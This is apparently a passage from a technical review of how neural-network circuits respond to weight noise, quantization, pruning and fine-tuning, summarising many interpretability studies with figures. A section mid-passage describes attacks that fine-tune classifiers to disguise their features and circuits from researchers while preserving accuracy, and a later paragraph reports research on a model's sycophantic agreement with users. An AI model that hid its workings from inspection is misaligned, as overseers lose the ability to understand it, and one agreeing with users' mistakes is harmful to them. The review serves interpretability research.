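This calculation follows one active feature, but a layer normally has many active at once. Suppose that 400 other features are as active as *u*, and that their directions are perpendicular to it and to each other. A random update equal to 20% of *W* shifts each of their edges to *v* by about 0.004. These shifts partly cancel, but together they change *v*'s value by about 0.004 × √400, or 0.08. That is 8% of what *u* contributes through its strong edge, although that edge has moved by only 0.4%. This interference can make a circuit unreliable even when its own edges barely change.

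Activation thresholds can hide a change or enlarge its effect. A ReLU neuron with an input of −0.5 still outputs zero if the input shifts by 0.08, so nothing downstream changes. With an input of −0.05, the same shift may make the neuron fire and send a new signal along all its outgoing edges.

Attention adds another nonlinearity. A head gives each earlier token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into shares of attention proportional to their exponentials. Suppose a Name Mover Head scores "Mary" 1 point higher than "John". "Mary" then gets 73% of the attention that the two names receive together. If the lead falls from 1 to 0.98, this share barely changes. But if a weight change lowers the lead by 2 points, "John" gets 73%, and the head copies the wrong name even if the weights that do the copying have not changed.

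Errors also add up from layer to layer, and the total depends on their directions. If each of 32 layers added an independent error of 0.08 to the value of the same feature, the total would typically be 0.08 × √32, or about 0.45. If all the errors had the same sign, the total would be 2.56.

### Gaussian noise in trained models

The most direct test of these predictions would be to add Gaussian noise to a trained model's weights and then measure a known circuit. Such experiments are hard to find. Studies that add such noise to language models mostly measure loss or accuracy.

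*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), a preprint, comes closest to testing the role of interference. It reports how large a perturbation each of 72 language models, with 30 million to 600 million parameters, tolerated before its loss rose by a fixed amount. This tolerance had a rank correlation of 0.83 with a margin-to-spread ratio, which compares the lead of correct predictions with the interference around them. The same relationship held in a simple linear memory. The models' tolerance for noise therefore varied as the interference argument would suggest, but we can't tell from this result which circuits failed first.

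Accuracy can also mislead about how far a circuit has moved. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random perturbations to pretrained models, kept the copies that did best on a task and combined their answers by voting. They proposed that the weight space around a large model contains many models that specialize in particular tasks. If so, small random weight changes would often usefully change what a model computes.

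Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but offered a simpler explanation. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, voting among noisy copies raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.6% to about 91%. Voting among copies with unchanged weights, each with a fixed random bias added to its output scores, reached 90.7%. Their first-order analysis also shows that small weight perturbations act mainly by shifting the output scores. The gains could therefore arise without any reorganisation inside the network.

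In the same experiments, adding noise to just one component of the first transformer block recovered at least 85% of the gain. Noise in the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, recovered 85–89%, while noise in the matrices that write directly into the residual stream recovered all of it. This fits the idea that the softmax absorbs some small changes, though the differences are modest and come from accuracy on one task.

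### Rounding the weights

Quantization provides better evidence. It saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values, which can be stored in fewer bits. At 4 bits, each row of a matrix can have at most 16 distinct values. Simple rounding doesn't target any particular circuit, although its errors are not independent Gaussian noise.

The preprint *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) measured both the errors in the weights and the features that survived them. Duan rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, ran the same text through the original and rounded versions of each model, and used a fixed sparse autoencoder to extract the features from both versions. A feature counted as surviving if its activations in the two versions correlated above 0.9.

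| Bits per weight | Average weight error, relative to average weight (Gemma-2-2B) | Surviving features, Pythia-70M | Surviving features, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2% | 98% | 99% |
| 7 | 2.4% | 86% | 81% |
| 6 | 4.9% | 62% | 51% |
| 5 | 10% | 38% | 28% |
| 4 | 21% | 15% | 12% |

Rounding to 8 bits therefore changes the weights about as much as the 1% random update, and almost every feature survives it. At 4 bits, the weight error is close to the 20% case, where a strong edge should move by only 0.4%, yet most features fall below the threshold. The single-edge calculation clearly underestimates the damage from rounding the whole model, probably because of interference and errors from earlier layers.

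The calculation does predict which features are most at risk. Random errors shift all edges by about the same absolute amount, so weak signals should degrade first. Duan found that after 6-bit rounding of Gemma-2-2B, 92% of features in the quarter with the highest peak activations survived, compared with 5% in the quarter with the lowest. Most of the features that did not survive were blurred rather than lost, and none had a correlation below 0.5. But these results are for single features, and a circuit might still work if a feature's correlation dropped to 0.8.

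Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, quantized Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ, which chooses its rounding to limit the error in each layer's output, and tested the model's recall of facts. For facts that the original model knew and the 4-bit model got wrong, they copied the original model's activations at the last token of the subject into an early layer of the 4-bit model. The probability of the right answer rose markedly, so the later layers could still process the fact once they received a clean signal. The same patch had almost no effect in a 2-bit model.

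The threshold and attention problems were severe in the 2-bit model. Each neuron in Llama's MLP layers has a gate whose sign largely determines whether the neuron is active. More than 30% of these signs flipped at 2 bits, and the most active 1% of neurons overlapped little with the original top 1% (a Jaccard index of about 0.1). Attention also spread out and moved to other tokens. At 4 bits, the gates and attention patterns stayed close to the original, even on facts the model got wrong.

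Zhou and colleagues also compared the 50 main directions of the activation errors with those of the original activations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was about 0.8 at 2 bits and 0.3 at 4 bits. Two random sets of 50 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would overlap by only about 50/4,096, or 0.012. Even the 4-bit errors, which they describe as resembling random noise, therefore fall largely on directions that the model uses. This is another reason why the calculation for random updates is too optimistic.

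Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, another preprint, measured the effect on a circuit most directly. They used the IOI task and rounded only the heads that retrieve the right name. They then split the effect on the logit difference into parts:

*H* = *D* − *R* − *B* − *N*

*D* is the direct contribution that the rounded heads lose, and *H* is the fall in the model's logit difference. The other terms measure compensation. *R* comes from copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the score of a name the model is about to repeat, and lower it less when the signal for that name weakens. *B* is the net response of all other heads and MLP layers, and *N* is the effect of the final normalisation step.

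When Gupta and colleagues rounded ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, the heads lost 1.70 logits, but the model's output fell by only 0.54. They deliberately chose a poor rounding scale, so the loss is larger than ordinary 4-bit rounding would cause. With a well-chosen scale, they could not make the retrieval heads of Pythia-1.4B or Pythia-2.8B lose even 0.5 logits, however many they rounded. This fits the prediction that a strong path tolerates random errors in its own weights. Duan's features fared much worse at 4 bits, but he rounded every layer, while Gupta and colleagues rounded only retrieval heads.

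Larger models compensated for less of the damage. The share of the heads' loss that reached the output, *H*/*D*, rose from 0.55 in Pythia-410M to 0.91 in Pythia-12B, although it varied in between. In OPT, another family of models, it rose from 0.41 at 125 million parameters to 0.98 at 6.7 billion. Ablating the heads produced a similar pattern. A loss of about 0.8 logits slightly improved Pythia-410M's output but lowered Pythia-12B's by 0.58. One reason is that copy-suppression heads cancel about 25% of the clean logit difference in the smallest model, compared with 5% in the largest, so reducing that cancellation can offset more of the loss in the smallest model.

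This matters for the study of fine-tuning because people often work out circuits in small models, where compensation hides more of the damage. The result comes from templated IOI sentences and one training run per model size. The researchers also never rounded the copy-suppression heads, so compensation could be smaller when the whole model is compressed.

Some evidence also suggests that circuit heads need precision more than other heads do. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) examines low-precision activations rather than weights in Llama-3.2-3B. Keeping the 30 heads most important for a retrieval task at 8 bits raised the retrieval score from 0.419 to 0.443, while doing the same for 30 random heads raised it to 0.427. The difference is in the expected direction but small.

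Coarser measures can miss these changes. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found that 4-bit and 8-bit quantization left the number of neurons that never fire largely unchanged, but this number can stay the same while the behavior of the other neurons changes in many ways.

### Removing weights

Pruning sets some weights to zero, either individually or in whole neurons or heads, and is often a much larger change than light rounding. If all neurons in an MLP layer had weights of similar size, removing 30% of the neurons would change each weight matrix by √0.3, or about 55%, of its Frobenius norm.

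Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, a preprint, made 12 pruned versions of GPT-2 small and examined the IOI circuit in each. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the MLP neurons, and chose the parts at random or by the size of their weights. They did not retrain the model afterwards. Before pruning, the average logit difference was 2.94 and accuracy was 94.8%. The results at 30% were:

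| What they removed | Logit difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, by weight size | 0.20 | 51.4% |
| Heads, at random | −0.71 | 36.4% |
| Neurons, at random | −0.90 | 35.6% |
| Neurons, by weight size | −2.48 | 17.7% |

In the last row, all 26 heads of the circuit were still in place with their weights intact, but the model consistently chose the wrong name. The combined contribution of the Name Mover Heads was now −31% of its original size, which means they worked against the right answer. One of them gave 60% of its attention to the repeated name and 12% to the right one. It could still copy a name, but the information that directed its attention had changed. This resembles the toy case in which the sign of an edge flips.

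Removing 70% of the neurons by weight size instead of 30% brought accuracy back up to 42%, but only because the wrong signal had faded along with the right one, leaving the model closer to guessing. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was also a poor guide to the circuit's condition. The model that got 17.7% right had a perplexity of 75, while the model with 30% of its heads removed at random did much better on the task despite a perplexity of 140.

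Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the reversal to the loss of the neurons with the largest weights, but they describe their method as removing the neurons with the smallest. Removing the smallest would be a gentler change, which would make the reversal more surprising. The study used one model and one random seed. It shows that a circuit can fail because of changes outside its own heads, but not how large those changes must be.

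Rounding and pruning seem to destroy mostly the same features. Duan compared 6-bit rounding with a level of pruning that raised perplexity by a similar amount. The two sets of lost features had a Jaccard index of 0.86 in Pythia-70M and 0.79 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.24 and 0.37 expected by chance for sets of these sizes. How often a feature is active matters as well as its strength. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) found that pruning destroyed frequently active features more often than rare ones in nearly all of its 17 conditions. That study trained new sparse autoencoders on the pruned models, which adds noise, but Duan saw the same tendency with a fixed autoencoder.

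Training a model to use fewer connections also lets the remaining weights adapt. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares GPT-2 before and after such training. On IOI and Greater-Than, the two versions shared about 40–50% of their most important heads. The overlap in individual attention links between tokens was only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. The training aimed to simplify the model's circuits rather than preserve them, so these results are a poor guide to ordinary fine-tuning.

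### A tiny change before training

The changes discussed so far were made after training, when only the network's layers can amplify them. A change made before training can have much larger effects, because every later update depends on the weights at that point.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, trained a small network to add numbers modulo 59. They penalised long connections between neurons, which made the trained network sparse enough to draw and inspect. They then repeated the training from the same starting weights plus Gaussian noise. Even when the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.000001, the trained network looked quite different between its second layer and its output, although its modules were mostly in the same positions.

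Even slow amplification can produce this. Over the 20,000 training steps, a difference that doubled every 1,000 steps would grow about a million-fold. Liu and colleagues conjecture that training has many branching points at which a tiny difference can lead to another solution. Their method also periodically swaps neurons to shorten connections, and these all-or-nothing swaps may amplify small differences more than ordinary training would. They judged the networks by eye on one toy task.

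As in pretraining, the early steps of a fine-tuning run can affect the later ones. But fine-tuning usually starts from a model that already has working circuits and makes far fewer updates than pretraining. Sensitivity at the start of pretraining therefore does not imply that fine-tuned circuits are equally fragile.

### Changes chosen to alter how a circuit looks

Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, chose the direction of the weight change instead of adding random noise. They fine-tuned image classifiers to change how the classifiers' features or circuits appear to a researcher, while keeping their outputs nearly the same.

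People often interpret a channel (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image) by finding the images that activate it most, either real photographs or synthetic images that an optimiser builds. The first attack, ProxPulse, minimises a weighted sum of two losses. One keeps the model's predictions on the training images close to the original predictions. The other raises each channel's lowest activations in a small region around a chosen target image, so that the search for the image that most activates the channel ends in that region.

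In their 2024 preprint, Nanfack and colleagues applied ProxPulse to AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers. After an attack on the fifth layer, nearly all of its channels had almost the same synthetic image, and their top photographs had changed too. Accuracy fell only from 56.5% to 56.0%. The channels still ranked most photographs in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.75, so their behaviour on ordinary images had changed much less than the synthetic images and top photographs suggested.

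This attack left the circuits mostly unchanged. The researchers scored every kernel, a small grid of weights that connects two channels, by the average of |*w* × ∂*f*/∂*w*| over its weights *w*, where *f* is the activation of the channel under study. The kernels with the highest scores form the circuit. After ProxPulse, the kernel ranking stayed close to the original, and in the example they drew, at least half of the circuit's channels in each earlier layer were the same as before.

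They then designed a second attack, CircuitBreaker, to change the scores. It keeps the synthetic image of the channel under study, but adds a penalty whenever a kernel from the original circuit outscores one from outside it. The attack lowered the correlation between old and new scores from nearly perfect to about 0.6, again with little loss of accuracy. The circuits drawn before and after the attack shared few channels, and both looked like plausible explanations of the same channel. The researchers tested four classifiers in all, the largest being ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201.

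The computation may have stayed in the same kernels while only their scores changed, since the scores depend on gradients. Or other kernels may have taken over part of the computation. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When the researchers kept only the attacked model's highest-scoring kernels, the channel's activations matched those of the original channel about as well as the old circuit's had, as long as they kept more than about half of the parameters. So the new circuit at least worked. Running the old kernels alone in the attacked model would show whether they had stopped working or only scored lower.

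CircuitBreaker shows that fine-tuning can push a circuit's parts down a ranking, but ordinary fine-tuning has no loss term that rewards doing so. The attack also became harder when the researchers targeted several circuits at once while preserving accuracy. Still, a plausible diagram from one model may not describe an equally accurate fine-tuned copy, particularly if whoever fine-tuned it had a reason to disguise how the model works.

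## Does a circuit found before fine-tuning still do its job afterwards?

Fine-tuning, unlike rounding and pruning, is meant to improve a model, so it may preserve or even strengthen a circuit that helps with the new data. In transfer tests, attention heads found in the base model mostly keep working after fine-tuning, but they don't always explain the fine-tuned model's improvements.

### The same heads in four models

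In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, which set the question for much of the later work, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) investigated why training a language model on arithmetic makes it better at keeping track of objects. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and end with a query such as "Box F contains the". Because the list names each object before its box, the model can't answer by finding "Box F" in the list and copying the next word. Guessing among the seven objects would give an accuracy of 0.14.

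The base model was Llama-7B, and the other three were fine-tuned from it. Vicuna-7B was trained on user-shared conversations, Goat-7B on synthetic arithmetic using LoRA, and FLoat-7B on the same arithmetic with all weights updated.

Prakash and colleagues searched the base model with path patching and found 90 attention heads. They then removed those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72. All MLP layers stayed in place throughout, so the test covers only the attention heads. The heads form four groups, which work in this order:

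1. Five Structure Reader heads act where the list mentions the queried box, and gather information about that part of the list.
2. Twenty Position Detector heads act on the box's name in the query, and work out where in the list the right object stands.
3. Seven Position Transmitter heads carry this position to the last word of the prompt.
4. Forty Value Fetcher heads use the position to find the object and copy it to the output.

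The researchers then ran the same heads, without any adjustment, in the three fine-tuned models and mean-ablated all other heads. For comparison, they averaged the accuracy of ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each token position.

| Model | Full model's accuracy | Old circuit's accuracy | Random circuits' accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (base) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
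| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

In Goat-7B, the old circuit's accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.73, which is better than the whole base model, so the lower faithfulness in the arithmetic models doesn't mean that the circuit got worse. But the circuit gained only 7 percentage points, compared with 16 for Goat-7B as a whole. The rest of the improvement depends on heads outside the circuit.

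The circuit improved in these models even though they were fine-tuned on unrelated data. Arithmetic problems contain no boxes, so nothing in the training data would have directly corrected the circuit if it had deteriorated.

The random circuits show that the choice of heads matters. However, they already failed in the base model, so they had no function for fine-tuning to damage. We therefore can't use them to test whether real mechanisms survive fine-tuning better than random paths do.

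### Where the improvement comes from

A circuit could stay accurate after fine-tuning but compute its answers differently. To check this, Prakash and colleagues built pairs of prompts that separate the object, the box's label and the object's position. In the position test, the first prompt contains a question about the third box in its list. The second has different objects and labels, and its question is about the first box. If a group of heads carries position, copying those heads' outputs from the first prompt into the second should make the model name the third object in the second list.

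In Llama-7B, 14 of the 20 Position Detectors and five of the seven Position Transmitters carried information about position, while all 40 Value Fetchers carried information about the object. None of the tests gave a clear result for the Structure Readers. When the researchers patched the same heads in the fine-tuned models, they found the same roles, and the Value Fetchers performed theirs better than in the base model.

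They then introduced cross-model activation patching to find out which step had improved. The method copies activations from one model to another on the same prompt:

1. Run Goat-7B on a box prompt and save the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run Llama-7B on the same prompt, but overwrite the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones.
3. Repeat this over many prompts and compare Llama-7B's accuracy with its usual 0.66 and with Goat-7B's 0.82.

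Copying the Value Fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B's performance to the level of the fine-tuned model. Copying the Position Transmitters' outputs also helped substantially. The results for FLoat-7B were similar.

The later layers of Llama-7B could read the heads' results after fine-tuning, so the models must still represent positions and objects in compatible ways. Fine-tuning could have changed the directions in which the heads write their results, and then those layers couldn't have read them.

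The Value Fetcher result is less informative about where the improvement began. These heads work last and their output contains the answer, so copying it also transfers any improvement in the earlier steps. Copying the Position Transmitters' output is a better test, because Llama-7B's own Value Fetchers must still turn the copied position into an answer. Accuracy rose in this test, which suggests that fine-tuning improved the position signal as well.

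### What fine-tuning added

Prakash and colleagues also repeated the whole search in the arithmetic models and found 175 heads in each, compared with 72 in the base model. In both cases, 54 of the original 72 heads reappeared in the same group. We would expect about four if the new groups were drawn at random from the model's 1,024 heads. The Jaccard index is still only 54/193, or 0.28, because the new circuits are much larger. The researchers describe them as approximately supersets of the old one, though both lack 13 of its 40 Value Fetchers.

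Some of this growth comes from how they ran the search. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't set a cutoff for how many to include, and they started from 200 heads in the fine-tuned models and 90 in the base model. The 103-head difference therefore doesn't measure how many heads fine-tuning added.

Many of the additional heads could already help in the base model. When the researchers ran Goat-7B's circuit alone in Llama-7B, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the full base model and 0.81 for the same circuit in Goat-7B. They suspect that some of the ablated heads in Llama-7B normally interfere with the right answer. If so, fine-tuning may have helped partly by weakening this interference, but they didn't test that.

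The fine-tuned models also show signs of more backup. Ablating all the Value Fetchers in Llama-7B's circuit lowered the full model's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.19. The corresponding groups in the arithmetic models are larger, with 68 heads each, but without them Goat-7B still scored 0.41 and FLoat-7B 0.51. Heads outside the identified circuits must have been retrieving some of the objects.

A circuit found before fine-tuning can keep working afterwards but contribute almost nothing to the model's improvement. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, trained small Llama 3 models on a larger model's answers to the box task. When they trained all the weights, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.78, but its original circuit's accuracy rose only from 0.70 to 0.71. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.75, and its circuit's from 0.65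 to 0.66.

The circuits had room to improve. When Wadhwa and colleagues trained only the circuit's heads in the larger of these models, about 11% of all its heads, the circuit reached 0.75 and the full model 0.77. With unrestricted training, most of the gain came from outside the circuit. A transfer test on the fully trained models would correctly show that the old circuit survived, but someone who studied only that circuit would miss nearly everything that training changed.

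### Strengthening, reversing and restoring a circuit

The box experiments use fine-tuning data that are either unrelated to the task or consistent with it. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) also trained a model against its own circuit. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 sentences from the IOI task and repeated the original circuit search by hand after different amounts of training.

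Chhabra and colleagues first used correct sentences. The table shows the logit difference. They report the size of the gap between the old and new circuits but not its direction, so the figures for the old circuit rest on the assumption that the new heads raised the score.

| Passes through the data | Full model | New circuit | Old circuit | Old circuit's share of the full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
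| 0 | 3.56 | – | 3.10 | 87% |
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 5.02 | 79% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 9.30 | 80% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 13.78 | 89% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 19.08 | 98% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 26.24 | 98% |

Here the heads in the original circuit account for most of the gain, and their share eventually grows. GPT-2 small already ranked the right name above the other almost every time, but the training loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens. Strengthening the heads that already produce this gap is an easy way to widen it.

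The circuit grew stronger in several ways. One Name Mover Head attended less to the wrong name and wrote its result more strongly. A former backup head became a regular Name Mover Head, and its contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8 after three passes. Some new heads also joined the circuit, doing the same jobs as the old ones. The heads that lower the score of the right name grew stronger too, even though they work against what the training rewards.

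Chhabra and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model on corrupted sentences. In one set, a random name replaced the right answer, so "Mark gave flowers to" continued with "Stephanie", whom the sentence had not mentioned. After three passes, the Name Mover Heads had lost their ability to copy the right name, and the S-Inhibition Heads steered attention away from both names, not just the wrong one. A test of accuracy alone would have missed most of this damage, because the model could still get the answer right by a small margin. In their example, "Mary" scored 21.70 and the runner-up, "Elizabeth", scored 21.40.

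Another set replaced the right answer with the giver's name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes over this set, the logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. The Name Mover Heads now copied the giver's name, and the heads that had suppressed the recipient's name now suppressed the giver's. Ablating the S-Inhibition Heads no longer made a significant difference. Many of the same parts still matter, but the circuit computes the opposite answer, as in the toy example where one edge changes sign.

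Further training on correct sentences restored the original mechanisms in both corrupted models, made them stronger than before, and added some new heads. Chhabra and colleagues found circuits with 95% and 96% faithfulness after this retraining. They saw the same pattern of strengthening, corruption and recovery on the Greater-Than task.

The circuit may have recovered because the corrupted model kept enough of it for training to rebuild it quickly, or because clean training favours these heads whatever the model's recent history. Chhabra and colleagues didn't compare the corrupted model with one that had never had the circuit, so their results don't show which explanation is right. The evidence also comes from one small model.

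### An old ability under a thin wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained small transformers on artificial tasks, so they knew which abilities each model had before fine-tuning. In their main experiment, a model learned to count how often a letter occurs in a string. Most training examples involved counting the letter "a", and in one version only one in a thousand involved counting "b".

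Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one. If *f* is the old ability, the new model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *g* is a small change to the result of *f*, which they call a wrapper. Judging by its outputs, the model appears to have lost the ability to count "a", but it still has that ability internally.

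They tested this in three ways:

- **Pruning.** They looked for the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate (the size of each training step), removing just 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count "a" and damaged the ability to count "b".
- **Probing.** They trained a linear model to read the number of "a"s from the activations after each layer. It usually succeeded about as well as it had on the original model.
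- **Retraining.** They fine-tuned the model on the old task again. With the rare "b", it relearned to count "a" in about 3,000 steps. A comparison model, which had learned to count "b" in pretraining instead, needed 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate. When "b" had been more common in pretraining, the old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps.

Pruning gives better evidence than probing or retraining. A probe can find information that the model no longer uses, and after retraining it is unclear how much of the ability the model learned anew. Removing a few neurons involves no training, so if the model can then count "a" again, most of the mechanism must have survived fine-tuning.

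Jain and colleagues repeated the probing and retraining on models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to avoid plot twists and then trained them to write twists again. One of the fine-tuned models wrote twists in only 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned model reached 56% and the control 31%. By 3,000 steps the fine-tuned model had lost this lead, with 75% to the control's 81%.

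The wrapper result depends on fine-tuning with a small learning rate. The experiments used two rates, a hundredth and a tenth of the average rate in pretraining. At the larger rate, the probe became less accurate when the model had rarely seen "b" in pretraining. In transformers compiled from a known program, the larger rate also changed which letters the model attended to, but only when the model couldn't use its old ability as a shortcut on the fine-tuning data.

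### A shortcut that fine-tuning leaves in place

A circuit that survives fine-tuning isn't always useful. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on photographs from ten classes and added a small box to some of the training images. The box's position revealed the class, so the classifiers learned to use the box. The researchers then fine-tuned the classifiers on 2,500 images without boxes to see whether they would stop relying on the box.

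They didn't. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers originally trained on images of which 60% contained the box. The last column is for a method that Lubana and colleagues designed to remove the shortcut.

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning designed to remove the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the right class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
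| Right box, but a different photograph | 83.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the classifiers still followed the box whenever it appeared, even if it contradicted the photograph. They did well on images without the box, so testing only on those would not have revealed the problem.

The classifiers' shortcut probably survived because the fine-tuning data hardly involved it. Images without boxes barely activate the box features, so the weight updates should do little to change what those features do. The box-tracking circuit in Llama-7B also survived, but it improved with training.

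Lubana and colleagues connect these results to the shape of the loss between two models. Let *θ*₁ be the weights before fine-tuning and *θ*₂ the weights after it. The models on the straight line between them have the weights

*θ*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*θ*₁ + *tθ*₂, with *t* between 0 and 1.

The two models are linearly mode-connected if both have a low loss on a dataset and the loss never rises above a straight line between their losses:

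*L*(*θ*(*t*)) ≤ (1 − *t*)*L*(*θ*₁) + *tL*(*θ*₂) for every *t*.

The model at *t* = 0.5 has the average of the two models' weights. This average should still work if both models do the same computation with the same parts, but if they use different parts, it may contain a weakened version of each. Reordering a network's neurons changes its weights but not its function, so researchers match up the two models' neurons before averaging.

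Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no such straight path exists, even after this matching, the two models must use different mechanisms. They prove this only for a simplified network with one hidden layer, but their experiments are consistent with the conjecture. With small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned classifiers stayed connected to the originals by such a path and still followed the box. With a large learning rate, the loss rose along the straight path, and the classifiers responded differently to changes in the box.

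The researchers point out that the conjecture doesn't work in reverse. For example, any two solutions of a linear model are connected, even if they use different parts of the input. So a barrier between a base model and its fine-tuned version is evidence that the mechanism changed, but a smooth path doesn't prove that it stayed the same.

Their definition of a mechanism is also broader than that of a circuit. Two models share a mechanism if their predictions are insensitive to the same changes in the input, such as moving the box. Two classifiers that detect the box with entirely different neurons would therefore count as sharing a mechanism. The results show that a learned dependence can survive fine-tuning, but they don't show that it still runs through the same nodes and edges.

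### Newer models

More recent studies make these comparisons in newer models, though none much larger than Llama-7B. Wadhwa and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Goat-7B's arithmetic data. The fine-tuned model scored 0.85 on the box task, and its entity-tracking circuit alone scored 0.81. Because they looked for this circuit in the fine-tuned model, the result confirms that a small set of heads accounts for most of that model's performance on the task, but not that the base model used the same heads.

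Two 2026 preprints compare base models directly with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to follow requests. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere and Ranka (2026) studied the heads that determine what a model does when a statement in the prompt contradicts what it learned in training, using three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Between 60% and 82% of the important nodes overlapped between the base and instruction-tuned versions, and instruction tuning mainly changed how strongly the heads acted. Even so, the instruction-tuned models were much more likely to reject a brief false statement in the prompt.

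Pandere and Ranka conclude that interpretability and control tools calibrated on a base model should transfer directly to its instruction-tuned version. An overlap of heads is not enough to support that conclusion. A tool that uses only the heads' locations may well transfer, but one that depends on the strength of each head would probably need recalibration.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B comes to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. Seven of the ten most important early heads were the same in the base and instruction-tuned models, as were nine of the ten most important late heads. Across heads, the effects in the two models correlated at 0.68 for the early group and 0.96 for the late group. Most parts of this mechanism therefore existed before instruction tuning.

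The early heads had become stronger. The ten strongest in the instruction-tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. This comparison probably overstates the change, because picking the heads that ended up strongest favours those that gained the most. A line fitted to the early heads has a slope of 1.33, which suggests a smaller increase.

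### Did the models already know how to do these tasks?

Nearly all of these experiments use tasks that the base model could already do. Llama-7B answered 66% of the box prompts correctly, and GPT-2 small was almost perfect at naming the recipient. When a working circuit already exists, strengthening it is an easy way to reduce the loss. We expect less continuity when fine-tuning teaches something new.

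Researchers can only test whether a circuit survives fine-tuning if they first found it in the base model, and they can't find a circuit for a task that the model fails. The evidence is therefore biased: it comes mostly from tasks that the base model can already do, where the circuit was likely to survive.

Some of the experiments partly answer the objection. GPT-2 small did not normally name the giver as the recipient, but when Chhabra and colleagues trained it to do so, it mostly repurposed existing heads. The counting model had hardly ever counted "b" before fine-tuning, yet it learned to do so by building on its ability to count "a". So fine-tuning can reuse old parts for a new behaviour, at least when the old and new tasks are closely related.

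The exceptions support the same conclusion. When the counting model had rarely seen "b" and couldn't solve the fine-tuning data using its count of "a", it learned the new task only with the larger learning rate. In the image experiments, some classifiers were first trained on images in which a box predicted the class perfectly, so they learned nothing useful about the photographs. Fine-tuning them on images without boxes changed their mechanism even at a small learning rate, because they had nothing suitable to reuse.

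How much of the old circuit remains in use may therefore depend mainly on how much of the new task the model can already do. In 2025, Xu Wang and colleagues tested this more directly with arithmetic tasks that their base models did badly. They found that the circuit's nodes largely stayed the same after fine-tuning, but many of the edges between them changed.

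## When does fine-tuning change the connections?

The transfer tests tracked attention heads but not the edges between them. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on arithmetic and counted how many nodes and edges entered or left the circuit during training.

### Arithmetic that the model first gets wrong

The main model was Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 24 layers and 1.4 billion parameters. The table shows its accuracy before fine-tuning, after LoRA with rank 32, and after full fine-tuning, which updates every weight.

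| Task | Example | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, up to 100 | 12 + 7 = | 46.9% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Addition and subtraction, up to 500 | – | 9.9% | 69.7% | 63.6% |
| Multiplication and division | 26 × 15 = | 39.8% | 96.3% | 95.8% |
| Next term of a sequence | 26, 66, 106, 146, | 15.7% | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| Least common multiple | LCM(200, 400) = | 18.8% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
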